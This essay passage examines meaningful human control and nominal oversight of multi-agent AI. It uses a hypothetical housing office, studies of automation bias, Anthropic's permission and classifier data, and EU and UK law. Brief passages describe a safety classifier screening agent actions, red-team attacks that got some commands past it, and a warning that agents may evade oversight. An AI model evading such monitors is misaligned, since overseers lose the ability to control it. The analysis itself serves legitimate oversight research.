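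Finally, explicit links must connect the actions of the AI agents to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link exists when a person making a morally significant decision knows at the time that it is morally significant. A backward link exists when an investigator can easily trace a result to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this demands more than the original tracing condition, and they warn that the backward link is harder to establish when several AI agents interact. At the housing office, the backward link could still hold if the fourth agent logs both rounds, because an investigator could then trace the family's four to the project manager's choice of a second reading. The forward link fails because she thought she was choosing a technical setting.

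### Whose reasons count

The people involved with a system often want different things. The council wants the neediest applicants housed first, the department wants no room to stand empty overnight, and the official wants a list she can defend. "Human moral reasons" could refer to any of these aims, so a critic can object that the tracking condition gives designers no usable target.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their definition leaves open whose reasons count. The reasons must be human, but they may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, and designers have to settle which are relevant for each use. An automated car should follow traffic laws and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. People can therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

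This reply is honest, and it offers a public office more guidance than it seems to. An elected council has a better claim to set housing priorities than a department or a software supplier, so the city has a way to rank the competing reasons. The danger is that the agents settle a conflict before anyone notices it. For example, the compromise between assessors put agreement among the agents ahead of accuracy about need, and no one had argued for that.

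Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to remove an ambiguity in the account. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise his argument by distinguishing motivating reasons, which a person believes she is acting on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whatever anyone feels. An official's wish to finish by five o'clock is a motivating reason. A family's need is a normative reason to give the family a room, even if everyone in the office is indifferent. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons.

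This reading keeps the official's wish to go home out of the allocation, but Veluwenkamp himself points out that some normative reasons may apply to everyone. If a system tracks a reason that everyone has, the tracking doesn't show whose system it is or who should be responsible for it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons can attach to people through their roles. A rule about confidential manuscripts binds a researcher as a member of her institute, even if the rule rests on reasons that anyone would have. This reply works well for one person in one role. At the housing office it would sort the reasons by role, but someone would still have to decide between them when they conflict.

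### Understanding the parts but not the whole

A second objection concerns tracing. An investigation might find a person who understands each agent but nobody who understands what the four do together. One could reply that this is true of most complex technology, and that nobody understands every part of an airliner either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. He has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. He has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. If he did his part and the system still prevented him from acting as he should, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

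Similarly, the project manager needs to know how the whole arrangement behaves, but not how any assessor translates a letter. She could have tested the arrangement by putting the same applications through all four agents in two languages and comparing the lists. If the suppliers' contracts allowed this, she was in a position to understand the fault, and the tracing condition arguably holds even though she never ran the test. If a supplier forbade joint testing, or changed its model so often that last month's results no longer applied, probably no one was in that position.

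This only partly answers the objection, because being in a position to understand is a weak safeguard. Tests reveal only the kinds of fault someone thought to look for. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but saw no need to stop the run.

### Building control in beforehand

A defender of AI-only collaboration can argue that people exercise their control at the design stage and don't need to take part afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this view some support. They suggest that a city could keep an automated car under control, even if the car can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, by giving it a separate lane where it would never meet any. The housing department could likewise have a person translate every letter before an assessor receives it, which would remove the source of the split ratings.

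Such measures work against problems that designers foresee. Methnani and colleagues point out that the designer of a multi-agent system cannot influence unexpected behaviour that emerges from the group. They propose "variable autonomy", which lets a user take over some or all parts of a running system and hand them back later. For example, caseworkers could take over the files on which the agents disagree and leave the unanimous ones to the agents. But someone has to notice when a change is necessary, and the unanimous files could contain an error that all the agents share, with nothing to reveal it.

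Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also doubt that design can settle every interaction in advance. They call for "designing for emergence", which means shaping the social, physical and technical surroundings so that good patterns of interaction are more likely to arise. A modest example would be a weekly meeting where caseworkers compare results by language. They leave open how much meaningful control is enough in a given setting, a question to be explored in practice. Until designers can answer it, their claim to have built in control beforehand is hard to verify for any system whose agents respond to one another.

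### Control as cooperation

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) think that much of this debate wrongly starts from what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person plans a task, instructs the machine, watches it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the outcome. They class meaningful human control as a type of supervision, and object that it has no shared definition and sets no threshold for how much an operator must understand. They also think that a moral domain of operation depends on how well people can specify its conditions, which they do poorly in a complex and changing environment.

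Tsamados and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data and usable for many tasks. These systems process too much, too fast, for a person to follow. Their outputs also vary, so an operator may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. Yet the systems depend on people throughout to write the prompts, check the outputs and try again. Tsamados and colleagues use the term negative control for a supervisor stepping in only to correct errors. They want positive control, in which people contribute to the system's behaviour all along.

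On this view, people and machines produce control together, as a team. The members need a shared understanding of their tasks, roles and limits, and a way for each to report a malfunction, a doubt or an action it is about to take. They reassign tasks as circumstances change. At the housing office, a caseworker would receive the second family's file while the assessors still disagreed. She could call the cousin, learn that there is no room to offer and tell the agents.

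The criticism applies better to rules that put a person in or on the loop than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require a supervisor. The alternative depends on a shared picture, which Tsamados and colleagues regard as arguably the hardest requirement to meet with foundation models. They also limit their definition of operational control to relations between people and machines, which excludes relations between machines. The caseworker in the example helps by joining the exchange, so the work on that file is no longer AI-only. Tsamados and colleagues' proposal is thus mainly a reason to bring people back in, which is practical for a few dozen split files a day but not for agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages.

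### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues, writing in September 2026, agree that watching an agent at work has limits. If a person approves every action, she gains little by delegating, and if she reviews only overall patterns, the harm may have happened before she sees it. They propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts.

Their main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Most of these requests came from students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head of the group would never have chosen to neglect them. The agent responded to "proximal" reasons, which are close to a single action, such as a full slot. It missed a "distal" reason, her general commitment to her students. The distinction comes from work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio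 on cars that can drive themselves. A car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

So that distal reasons guide the agent, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it, she states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand the matter to a person for direct intervention. After each period of work, she compares the record with the agenda, looks for patterns that no single action reveals, and revises the agenda.

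The method requires an agenda that can express reasons with exceptions, which a flat list of rules can't do. The person who inspects the records must be able to read them, so a million separate justifications would not help her. Her revisions must also take effect before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues think that deployed agents do not yet meet these requirements in any substantial sense. They conclude that if high-risk uses need anticipatory oversight, organisations should postpone those uses.

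They also acknowledge that an organisation could write agendas and hold inspections without changing anything. They think the requirements make such a pretence easier to detect but don't prevent it.

The method looks promising for the two families. In its agenda, the city could state that language must not affect an applicant's chances and require the fourth agent to refer a file to a caseworker whenever two ratings differ by more than one level. Comparing results by language each month would reveal faults that the referral rule missed.

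However, Baum and colleagues cover only one person supervising one or more agents. They exclude systems in which agents negotiate jointly, several people share the oversight, or an institution is in charge. The last two exclusions apply to the housing office, since the council, the department and the official all have a part in oversight and the agents work for a city. The first may also apply, since assessors that move towards one another's ratings come close to negotiating.

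Baum and colleagues trace the obstacle to their analysis of responsibility, since their method of supervision could accommodate several people in charge. In their account, a person is responsible through her role, and the agenda sets out the reasons that role gives her. When agents settle a matter among themselves, responsibility is spread across several relations between people and agents and across the agents' interactions with each other. If the city's agent and a hostel's agent agree on a condition for a booking, both may stay within their agendas even though neither agenda contains a reason for that condition. Baum and colleagues suggest distributed agendas and layered inspection as possible extensions but do not develop them. A city could still adopt the agenda and the inspections as good practice, but it would have to work out for itself who is responsible for what the agents agree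 on.

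## Human oversight in name only

Oversight is nominal when a person holds the role on paper but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. Agendas, inspections and signatures that change nothing are examples. Nominal oversight is easier to test for than meaningful human control because it is a defect in a particular person's job, while meaningful human control concerns a whole system and everyone around it.

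### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to do that. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible for averting the risk. All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

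Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. The housing official can refuse to sign the list. But if 400 people then go without a decision and the agents produce the same list the next morning, her refusal only delays the errors. She has some power over the list as a whole, but she can do almost nothing to change one family's place on it.

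Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what an intervention would achieve. This knowledge needn't be perfect. The official sees a name, a final urgency level and a short reason, but not the assessors' first ratings, so she can't tell which family she should use her power for.

A lack of power may also affect how people see their own knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight of drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. They may have known just as much, but an official who thinks her signature makes no difference has little reason to find out what she is signing.

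Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can undermine it, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The official has 400 similar entries in front of her, so she may lack self-control even though she is free and sober.

Finally, she must intend to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. Her intentions may stop fitting the role if her manager also judges her by how many rooms are full by evening. Sterz and colleagues note that even a duty to explain can backfire, because people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave an output alone if they have no good explanation ready. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which connects the four conditions with research on job design, says that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions. It suggests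 that a motivating and satisfying job could make suitable intentions more likely.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

The city could print every rating and every message beside each name, but the official would need time to read them. If she worked eight hours without a break, she would have 72 seconds for each of 400 cases. If the agents exchanged 30 messages per case, she would have 2.4 seconds per message, enough to read about ten words at 240 words a minute, with no time to think or to telephone anyone. At ten minutes a case, the day's list would take nearly 67 hours, so the city would need more than eight officials working full days.

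The share of errors she stops is the product of three chances. In an invented example, she reads one case in ten closely and notices 60 percent of the errors in those cases. She can reverse only half of the errors she notices, because for the rest the room has gone or nobody can reach the family. She therefore stops 3 percent of all errors (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03). If the agents misjudge 20 applicants a day, she stops about three of the 100 errors they make in a five-day week.

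If training enabled her to notice every error in the files she reads closely, the figure would rise only to 5 percent. If every error she notices could be reversed, it would rise to 6 percent. Reading all 400 files closely would raise it to 30 percent, but that would take the extra officials. The calculation assumes that the files she picks are no more likely than others to contain errors. She would catch more errors if faulty cases looked odd, and fewer if they looked ordinary, as a four does when it is really a compromise between assessors.

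### Automation bias

Engineers met this problem in factories and power stations long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. A blog post, *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes her point that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She based this on vigilance studies going back to 1950. Bainbridge also observed that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks that preparation and acts on minimal information.

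The half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to the housing official's work, because her screen is full rather than empty. Her difficulty is finding the few problem entries in a long list where most are fine.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The official would make such an error if she overlooked a family because its file wasn't flagged. Automation bias can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An example would be if the official read the sister's letter, saw that it didn't offer a room, and still accepted the rating of two.

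Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. After a long period without bad consequences, this inattention can turn into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". As the city's agents improve, they may therefore make fewer errors while the official becomes less able to find them. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), but warning people about it may not be enough to remove it.

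### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other papers on oversight in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise the discretion of a human decision-maker, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

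Green first objects that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from the risk scores that tools gave defendants, but typically in harmful ways. They frequently detained people whom the tool recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In studies, automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

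Explanations may not make up for the official's lack of knowledge. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its mistakes. A paragraph of reasons beside each name might make the official more confident without making her decisions more accurate.

Green's second objection is that the policies legitimise bad systems. If an agency points to a human reviewer, the public may accept an algorithm it would otherwise reject, and blame for errors can shift to the reviewer. He also rejects frequent overrides as a sign of quality, arguing that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many corrections.

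Human review sometimes works. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes. Researchers are also still studying how to help reviewers. One promising method asks people to make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's. The evidence still supports Green's recommendation to put the burden of proof on agencies that rely on human review.

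### Professionals and a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers who make comparable decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public played the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of an invested loan to pay back.

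The researchers used these results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both characteristics out. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with a model's recommendations. They earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. Those with a model saw how it weighed each characteristic. The researchers also told users of a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

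Despite that warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow a generic model than a fair one. When they chose alone, they favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, while generic models led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

The professionals often went against the models' recommendations, however. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers still took on some of the models' bias.

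Only a few euros were at stake, and nobody lost a job or a loan, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a housing office. The result still shows why a general warning is a weak form of epistemic access. The professionals knew that the model could be biased and had full power to choose the other applicant. In interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which raises doubts about whether overseers have fitting intentions. The European Commission's own summary (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

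### What users of a coding agent approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of the prompts in which it asks permission for a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, since most of the actions are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. To test that, researchers would need to give users actions with a known error and see whether they find it.

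In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In the housing office example, which uses invented figures, the official has a 6 percent chance of both reading a case closely and noticing an error. At 72 seconds a case, she would finish her fiftieth case in an hour.

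There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an official who knows that a family may sleep outside might check more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. However, research on attention would predict the decline over a session.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by their 750th session. Over the same period, interruptions rise from 5 percent of the agent's turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step but continue to monitor the work and intervene when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting,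 at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits that reading. But the figures include only problems that users noticed, so the number they missed is unknown.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. In data from Anthropic's wider customer base, humans had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, according to classifications by Anthropic's own model. These users were mostly directing work they had requested themselves. The housing official, by contrast, receives the finished work of four agents without talking to any of them.

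### Monitoring, choosing and taking part

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both the official's signature and a programmer's running conversation with an agent. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between such arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their model, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The option to stop the machine doesn't count as a result.

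| Class | Real queries | A driver using a route planner | The housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the process finish or stop it | Accepts or rejects a single route | The official signs or rejects one list |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output | Picks one of several routes | The official picks one of several lists, each using a different method for split ratings |
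| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit, and computation in between | Helps decide where and when to go, then the stops and the type of route | Caseworkers answer the agents' questions about letters and families while the ranking is still open |

Mathematically, a machine under trivial monitoring computes a total function, meaning that its input alone determines its output unless someone stops it. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns its problem into a single question for a person and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can send the person questions repeatedly and use each answer in its next steps.

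The official is a trivial monitor by this classification, however carefully she reads. Chiodo and colleagues classify the safety driver of an Uber test car involved in a fatal 2018 crash the same way. She could brake or take the wheel but could not alter the system's decisions in more complex ways. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes, during which she had nothing to do. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver, who was looking down, until 0.2 seconds before impact. A warning that late makes the power to intervene close to a pseudo-option.

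Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, although it becomes harder to tell whose contribution decided the result. But the classes describe the influence a person could have, which she may not use. A coding session with a hundred permission prompts probably counts as involved interaction, since the agent looks for another route after a refusal. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement.

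Human limits also matter in choosing between the classes. A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions. In theory, one choice at the end could replace them, but the person would have to choose from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, which is too long to read.

### Exceptions and samples

One way to give the official more time per case is to send her fewer cases. If the assessors disagree on 40 of the 400 files and she sees only those, she has 12 minutes for each, enough for a telephone call. Sterz and colleagues list such preselection as one measure that can improve epistemic access. In one method they describe, a system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person picks among them. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from these sets.

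Supervision by exception works only as well as the rule that selects the exceptions, and a rule based on disagreement misses any error that all three assessors share. An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and will act on it, and OpenAI's June 27 alert did not.

Random samples cover the files that no rule would select. Suppose a caseworker spends her whole day checking 20 random files, at 24 minutes each. If 5 percent of all ratings are wrong, her daily sample will contain one wrong rating on average, and the chance of at least one is 64 percent. After 20 working days she will have checked 400 files and have a fair estimate of the error rate. She should rate each file before she sees the agents' rating.

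Sampling does little for the families it misses. Even a caseworker who corrected every error in her sample would stop only 5 percent of the day's errors. Her findings can help the other families only if someone with the power to change the assessors' instructions or suspend the system acts on them.

### Moving people upstream

People might do better at setting goals and limits than at checking actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Plans come rarely, cover the whole task and leave time to change course. The higher rejection rate suggests that people give plans more thought, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. A user may turn down a safe plan because she wanted something else.

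Green would have the institution make the main decision earlier. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any proposed human review works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. The housing department could gather such evidence by planting known errors in trial lists and counting how many the official finds, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If she found only one in twenty, the department couldn't present her signature as a safeguard.

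Upstream decisions, like any control set in advance, can't cover every case. A council can also be an overseer in name only, for instance if it receives a long technical assessment an hour before the vote and the contract is already running. The four conditions apply to the council as they do to the official. Moving people upstream is still the most promising of these replies for systems that exchange thousands of messages, as long as someone examines individual cases afterwards and can send the rules back for revision.

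### AI systems that check other AI systems

An automated check doesn't tire after 50 prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, its "auto mode", which uses a classifier to screen each of the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they caught. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 of 1,053, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If the only aim were to stop dangerous commands of this kind, there would be little reason to keep a human reviewer.

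The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, though, and the comparison comes from the company that sells the product. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples designed to get past it. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7 percent. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A misjudged housing application may contain nothing as obviously dangerous as a command that deletes a database. The checker would have to recognise need, which the assessors got wrong, and it could repeat their mistake if it ran on the same model.

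AI can also help people do their own checking. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that are hard to answer without expert knowledge. In the first study, 192 people discussed such questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants researched the model's claims online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The model dates from 2023, and a newer one would make fewer errors. But people would have even more reason to defer to it, and the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

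An AI checker may work well without being human oversight. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with the authority to influence the system. On that definition, a classifier that blocks commands on its own is a safeguard but not human oversight. It becomes part of human oversight when a person uses it to supervise, and that person must then meet the four conditions with respect to the checker as well. Auto mode keeps some human oversight. Users can add rules about what it must never allow, and Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

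Suppose the city adds a fifth agent that compares the finished list with the files. The official could decide what it checks for, such as different ratings for similar families. She could receive the cases it flags, with enough time to investigate and the power to change a rating. Each month she could plant errors to test the agent and have caseworkers, without help from any agent, read a random sample of the files it passed. She would then be overseeing the allocation, using the fifth agent as a tool. If the agent only put a green mark beside each name and she signed as before, her oversight would still be nominal.

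## What the law counts as human involvement

Several legal texts now distinguish real human involvement from a signature like the housing official's. Most of them suit a single program with a single reviewer, so they are harder to apply when agents act on one another's outputs.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995. The rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

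Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

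According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if a person routinely passes on the system's output without influencing the result. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. Without these requirements, an office could avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by adding a signature.

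The housing official would probably fail this test. She has the authority to refuse the list, but she sees too little of each case to assess it. The city would then need one of the exceptions. The allocation doesn't depend on a contract, and a family with nowhere to sleep can hardly consent freely, so the exception would have to be a law that authorises automated allocation.

Even a careful official could miss some decisions. If 30 applications lack proof of income and the fourth agent leaves them out of the ranking, they never appear on her list. Those applicants are denied a place by a fully automated decision, however well she reviews the others.

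### When the score is the decision

In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide where in a chain of steps the decision lies. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

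The CJEU held that the credit score can be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. The same score would have a different legal status if banks often lent to people with low scores.

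The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted. The agency would then owe the woman no information about its automated decision, and the bank would owe her information that it generally didn't have. They confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

At the housing office, the finished list most resembles the credit score. If the official almost never changes it, the list probably counts as the decision and her signature as a formality.

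It is harder to say whether each assessor agent also makes a decision. Suppose the fourth agent follows the majority, and all three assessors rate a family at two. Changing any one rating would leave the result at two, so no single rating was decisive, although together they determined the result. If two assessors rate the family at five and one at two, changing either five to a two would change the result, so each five was decisive but the two was not. A court that examined each rating separately would therefore find that a given supplier's agent made a decision in some files but not in others, and that no assessor made one in the unanimous files.

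Courts don't have to read the judgment this way. The CJEU's broad concept of a decision and its concern about circumvention suggest that a court could treat the three ratings and the method of combining them as one decision. That would make more sense, but the CJEU has not ruled on such a case. In SCHUFA, one company produced a single score and another used it.

The GDPR places these duties mainly on the "controller", the party that decides why and how an organisation uses personal data. SCHUFA was a controller, but the city's suppliers may be only "processors", which handle data on the city's instructions. In that case the city must answer for ratings whose origin it can't inspect, much like the bank in the CJEU's reasoning, unless its contracts oblige the suppliers to provide the information.

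### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how a particular decision was made, whereas the EU's AI Act starts with a system's design. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance.

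As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

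Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where at least two people must generally confirm it. For a housing list, a provider could meet Article 14 with well-designed controls that the official never uses.

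These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as public assistance, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27 and delayed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as public assistance, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

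In draft guidelines of May 2026, which Nugteren discusses, the European Commission proposed to treat linked components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision. Under this proposal, the city couldn't avoid the Act by describing each assessor as a minor tool. If the city had put the four agents together itself, it might also count as the provider of the combined system and have a provider's duty to design the oversight.

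The proposal covers less when agents belong to different owners. The hostels' booking agents may have no high-risk purpose of their own, even if their combined conditions make families without papers wait longest. Nugteren also notes that the Act gives deployers no framework for stating their requirements, such as logs of the exchanges between agents, before they buy a multi-agent system. If the suppliers don't have to document how their agents interact, the city can't check those interactions.

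Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no measure of effectiveness, such as the share of errors an overseer must catch. Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's requirements into specifications. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft, although the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. As of April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning may evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent system whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

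What Article 14 requires depends heavily on the setting, and the stop button is an example. Stopping the fourth agent at noon may leave three assessors producing ratings that nobody collects and 400 applicants without an answer. For this system, a safe state would have to include a way for people to allocate the rooms without the agents.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

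The Act also changed the rules for solely automated decisions. Since February 5, 2026, organisations in the UK may generally make significant decisions about people this way if they provide safeguards. They must inform the person, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply when they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

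The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explained the test in draft guidance dated March 31. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) names five things that the person involved should do or have. She should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
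- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should meet these criteria for every decision before it applies to anyone, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

The guidance fits the housing office well because it gives a refusal of housing support as an example of a decision with a legal effect. The official is not meaningfully involved, having only 72 seconds per case and no access to the applications. A caseworker who reads 20 random files and can change their ratings before the rooms are allocated is involved in those 20 decisions, but the other 380 remain solely automated. The weekly meeting that revises the assessors' instructions does not count as human involvement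 in the decisions.

This strictness is justified because people who write general instructions have never considered the mother of two, and she is entitled to more than rules that work well on average. But an organisation gets no credit under this test for upstream control, which may be the more effective use of people's time. A city might then spend its staff hours on hurried individual reviews because only those could put a decision outside the scope of the rules. The safeguards reduce this pressure somewhat, since the city may lawfully admit that no one reviewed a case and offer the applicant a proper review on request. However, a review the next day is too late for someone who needs an emergency room.

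In its guidance, the ICO also regards a decision as human if a person sets a simple rule and a program merely applies it, as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept. If the council decided that applications without proof of income are invalid, excluding those 30 applicants would arguably be the council's decision, and the safeguards would not apply. Oddly, the safeguards would apply if the fourth agent made the same choice by evaluating the files. Applicants could at least challenge the council's rule politically, while few people would know of the agent's choice.

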